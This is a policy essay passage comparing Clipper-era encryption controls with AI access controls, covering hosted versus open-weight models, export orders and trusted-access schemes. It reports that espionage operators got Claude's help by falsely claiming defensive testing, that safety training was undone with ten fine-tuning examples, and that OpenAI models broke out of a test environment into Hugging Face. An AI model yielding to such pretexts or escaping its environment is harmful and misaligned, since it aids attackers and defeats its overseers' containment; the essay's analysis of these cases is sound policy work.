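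*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was much weaker at hacking than the best closed models. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to a complete attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. Another test used 41 flaws in the program that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

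The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get much less from them. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten trials is too little evidence to show that the true rate is 10%.

### What withdrawal does

The government could have listened to calls on a Clipper phone but could not have switched the phone off. The June order on Fable 5 showed that a government can cut off access to a hosted model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the model without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

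*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai, a rival developer, released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any company could run across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model a day later. Training a model takes longer than a day, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 ready, but it could still choose how to advertise it.

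Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise almost certainly came before the June order, and low prices are a likelier cause than the order. Because OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around, the figures show only that switching is easy for some users. A provider that withdraws a model gives those users a reason to switch.

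Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw access to it. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run them on classified networks cut off from the internet, without negotiating a usage policy. A dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon over such a policy could not arise with these models.

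*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers share capable weights under suitable conditions and withhold them when there is a credible threat of misuse. The conditions would be hard to enforce once the weights leaked, as Meta found in 2023 when someone posted LLaMA online.

### A hospital and an extortion gang

Suppose a hospital's security team and a gang that extorts hospitals each want a phone that nobody can tap and an AI model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

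In 1994 a Clipper phone would have suited the hospital fairly well. The gang could not have listened to the team discussing its defences, and the team had little to fear from a court order. The main drawbacks were the price and that the other person needed a compatible phone. The gang's members mostly needed to talk to one another, so they could have avoided escrow by buying AT&T phones without the Clipper chip.

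Today both can open an ordinary account for a hosted model. Fable 5.2 will look for software flaws for either of them but will not write exploits. Both may ask the same question about the same hospital software, so a filter cannot reliably tell them apart. But the provider can keep a record of the gang's requests and close its account if a pattern emerges. Lying can work for a while, as it did in the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, where the operators got Claude's help by claiming the work was defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators broke into only a few of their targets.

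Under a trusted-access programme, the hospital could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access. To get the looser safeguards for writing exploits, the gang would have to set up a testing firm that could pass Anthropic's checks. A rich gang might manage this, but doing so would leave records the police could trace.

Stealing an approved account would probably be easier. A gang already inside the hospital's network might find the security team's API key. Even if the team changed the key every week, the gang could do serious damage before the next change. Vetting the hospital therefore gives the gang a new reason to attack its security team.

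With an open-weight model, the hospital can keep its code and patient records in its own building, which ordinary hosting does not allow, but it has to buy or rent the hardware. The gang gets the same model, with nobody monitoring it, and can retrain it to stop refusing. Gomes cites researchers who undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. They did this through OpenAI's retraining service as well as on an open model, so hosted models have the same weakness if their providers let customers retrain them, though a provider can inspect the examples that customers upload.

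The two products differ most in how the gang's copy affects the hospital. A secure phone protects its owner but doesn't attack anyone, so the gang's purchase of one hurt the police but did not directly harm the hospital. The gang can use a model that writes exploits to attack the hospital. The hospital therefore benefits if the gang's model is worse than the hospital's or arrives later, which is the best reason to restrict AI models more than ciphers.

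Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital with those problems would gain more from fixing them than from a better model.

### Privacy by default

Key escrow denied users privacy from the government. Hosting withholds the model from users and also reduces their privacy, because the host can read their content.

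A hosted model's servers decrypt every request, whereas a Clipper call stayed secret from the government until the two agencies released a key. American courts issued roughly 1,480 criminal and intelligence surveillance orders a year around 1993. If a million people had owned Clipper phones and each order had led to the release of one phone's key, police could have decoded the calls of about 0.15% of those phones each year.

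This large difference does not make hosting hundreds of times more intrusive. A classifier that scans a request without storing it does less harm than a detective listening to a private call. Customers also know that the company processes what they type, whereas wiretap targets don't know that police are listening. The risk depends mostly on how long the provider keeps the text and who can ask for it.

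Both arrangements can now apply to the same phone. If an encrypted messaging app offers an AI assistant that runs on a company's servers, a user who asks for a summary of a conversation sends the whole conversation to those servers. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) argues that police access and algorithms that use large amounts of data are both incompatible with the confidentiality of end-to-end encryption, especially when users do not know the risks. A company can add the assistant without being ordered to, and many users will welcome it.

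### Who profits

Phone makers gained little from escrow beyond government orders. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the policy finally ended because the industry warned that it would hold back American technology companies' growth abroad. Blaze puts more weight on the cost of the hardware and the danger of the key database. The explanations are compatible, since companies had less to gain from a costly product that foreigners distrusted.

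Providers of hosted models have the opposite incentive. They charge for every request, and keeping the weights secret stops rivals from selling the same model. They would also gain customers if governments restricted open models. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial lead.

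This is a good reason to check the labs' warnings against outside tests, such as those by the UK AI Security Institute, but it does not make the warnings false. The labs' interests also do not always match the government's. The June order, for example, cost Anthropic sales.

The profit motive also gives customers some influence. Anthropic rewrote its plans for keeping customers' data after businesses objected. Clipper's escrow agencies had no sales to lose, and NIST had set aside a similar complaint about the reuse of unit keys.

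### Copying and making

A cipher can be short enough to print on a T-shirt. Activists did this with the RSA encryption method in the 1990s, and the shirts technically counted as weapons exports, according to Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back*. The AI model Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year, which would make it 8 to 43 times higher after three years. But Gomes cites Stanford's finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

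The comparison with encryption therefore fits older AI abilities better than the newest ones. Controls on a new model can hold for a while because few companies can build one as capable. The controls weaken as others catch up and publish, and officials then face much the same problem they did with PGP.

### Trusting the custodian

Clipper's users had to trust the government with their keys, and a hosted model's users have to trust the provider with their requests. Clipper was better designed in one respect, because releasing a key took two agencies. A provider writes the rules, decides who has broken them and closes accounts without needing anyone else's agreement, though a court can still hear a lawsuit afterward.

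Outside checks on AI models are also immature. A post on the website of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, notes that cryptography eventually gained standards, certification schemes and independent testing laboratories, which let buyers rely on evidence instead of the seller's word. The post, which the company QA sponsored, says AI is a long way from that point. AI developers often still choose who tests their models, much as the government chose Skipjack's reviewers.

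Both systems create a target for thieves. *Position Paper* (2024) cites research suggesting that a state might be able to steal the weights of leading models. A thief with Clipper's keys could have listened to the phone owners' calls, whereas a thief with a model's weights would mainly endanger people who are not the provider's customers. Customers therefore have less reason to press the provider for better security, and governments have more reason to require it.

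Unlike a stored key, a model can also do damage while its owner still holds it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the system. Vetting customers or keeping the weights secret would not have prevented the attack.

### RAND's comparison

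Vermeer (2024) makes the most systematic use of the encryption case in RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, which compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asks whether each technology carries security or safety risks, has both civilian and military uses, is hard to develop, and involves physical things that governments can control. Nuclear technology meets all four criteria. Encryption meets the first two, but it is easy to develop and involves nothing physical that governments can control.

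Vermeer calls American encryption policy a "cautionary tale", though his account includes an early success. In the 1970s the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research, and warned an engineering society that a symposium would break the arms-export rules. Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA changed course and worked with the foundation and a universities' council. The three agreed that some national security review of research was legitimate, and they agreed on its limits. That consensus faded as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption and companies felt shut out of decisions.

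By this account, Clipper arrived after the agreement had broken down and did nothing to restore it. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* instead treats Clipper as the start of the conflict. Vermeer's longer history is more useful for AI policy because it includes a case in which officials and researchers agreed on limits.

On AI, he says governments should be wary of any policy that depends on controlling the spread of software or model weights, and of setting national security against economic strength. The harm from encryption controls also outlasted them. Developers had built weak export versions into their standards, and researchers were still finding security holes as a result in 2015 and in 2023, when the holes were in a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

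The warning about weights applies to open models but much less to hosted ones, because a host does not distribute the weights. The warning about economic strength fits the June order well, because it cut off an American company's paying customers.

Vermeer thinks nuclear controls may be a useful guide if AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that officials can monitor. If it is dangerous but easy to develop, he warns against aggressive controls and prefers the way biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering.

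A leading model now fits the first description, and within a year or so an open model with similar abilities may be closer to the second, so his advice for the same ability could change over time. He also thinks the possible dangers of AI are greater than those of encryption, which makes a short delay worth more than it was in the 1990s.

### Where the others disagree

Vermeer and Gomes both prefer to control physical things. Gomes argues that officials should put safeguards in the computing hardware because they cannot hold back the weights. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical of hardware controls, since developers keep finding ways to get more from fewer chips. It expects people to get around any single control, so it recommends several layers, including limits on who can run requests, which requests they can run, and at what scale.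 Those limits amount to structured access. Graylin and Rosenwasser think restrictions on chips and on models have both backfired by encouraging China to build its own and give the results away.

Chatham House has the better argument against relying on chips alone. But its layers of control overlap less than they seem to, because a user with an open model avoids the limits on requests and faces only the limits on hardware.

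Corgea, a security company, draws on the 1990s to argue that export restrictions mainly burden honest security teams, because attackers were never going to apply for a licence. But it concedes that hosting gives officials a point of control they never had over encryption. The ISACA post makes the same distinction, because a government can now end access altogether. Corgea still expects the controls to collapse as they did before, but its concession is a reason to doubt that they will collapse as quickly, at least for hosted models.

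Both sides of the argument over AI chips treat Clipper as something to avoid. NVIDIA cites it as a reason not to build controls into chips, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill it supports prohibits backdoors and kill switches.

The law firm Jones Walker instead presents Clipper as an early clash between government power and technology companies' safety measures, leading up to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The comparison is weak because the safety measure in 1993 belonged to the government, and AT&T agreed to sell it, while Anthropic refused to drop its own limits on how the military could use its models. Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a phone is a closer precedent.
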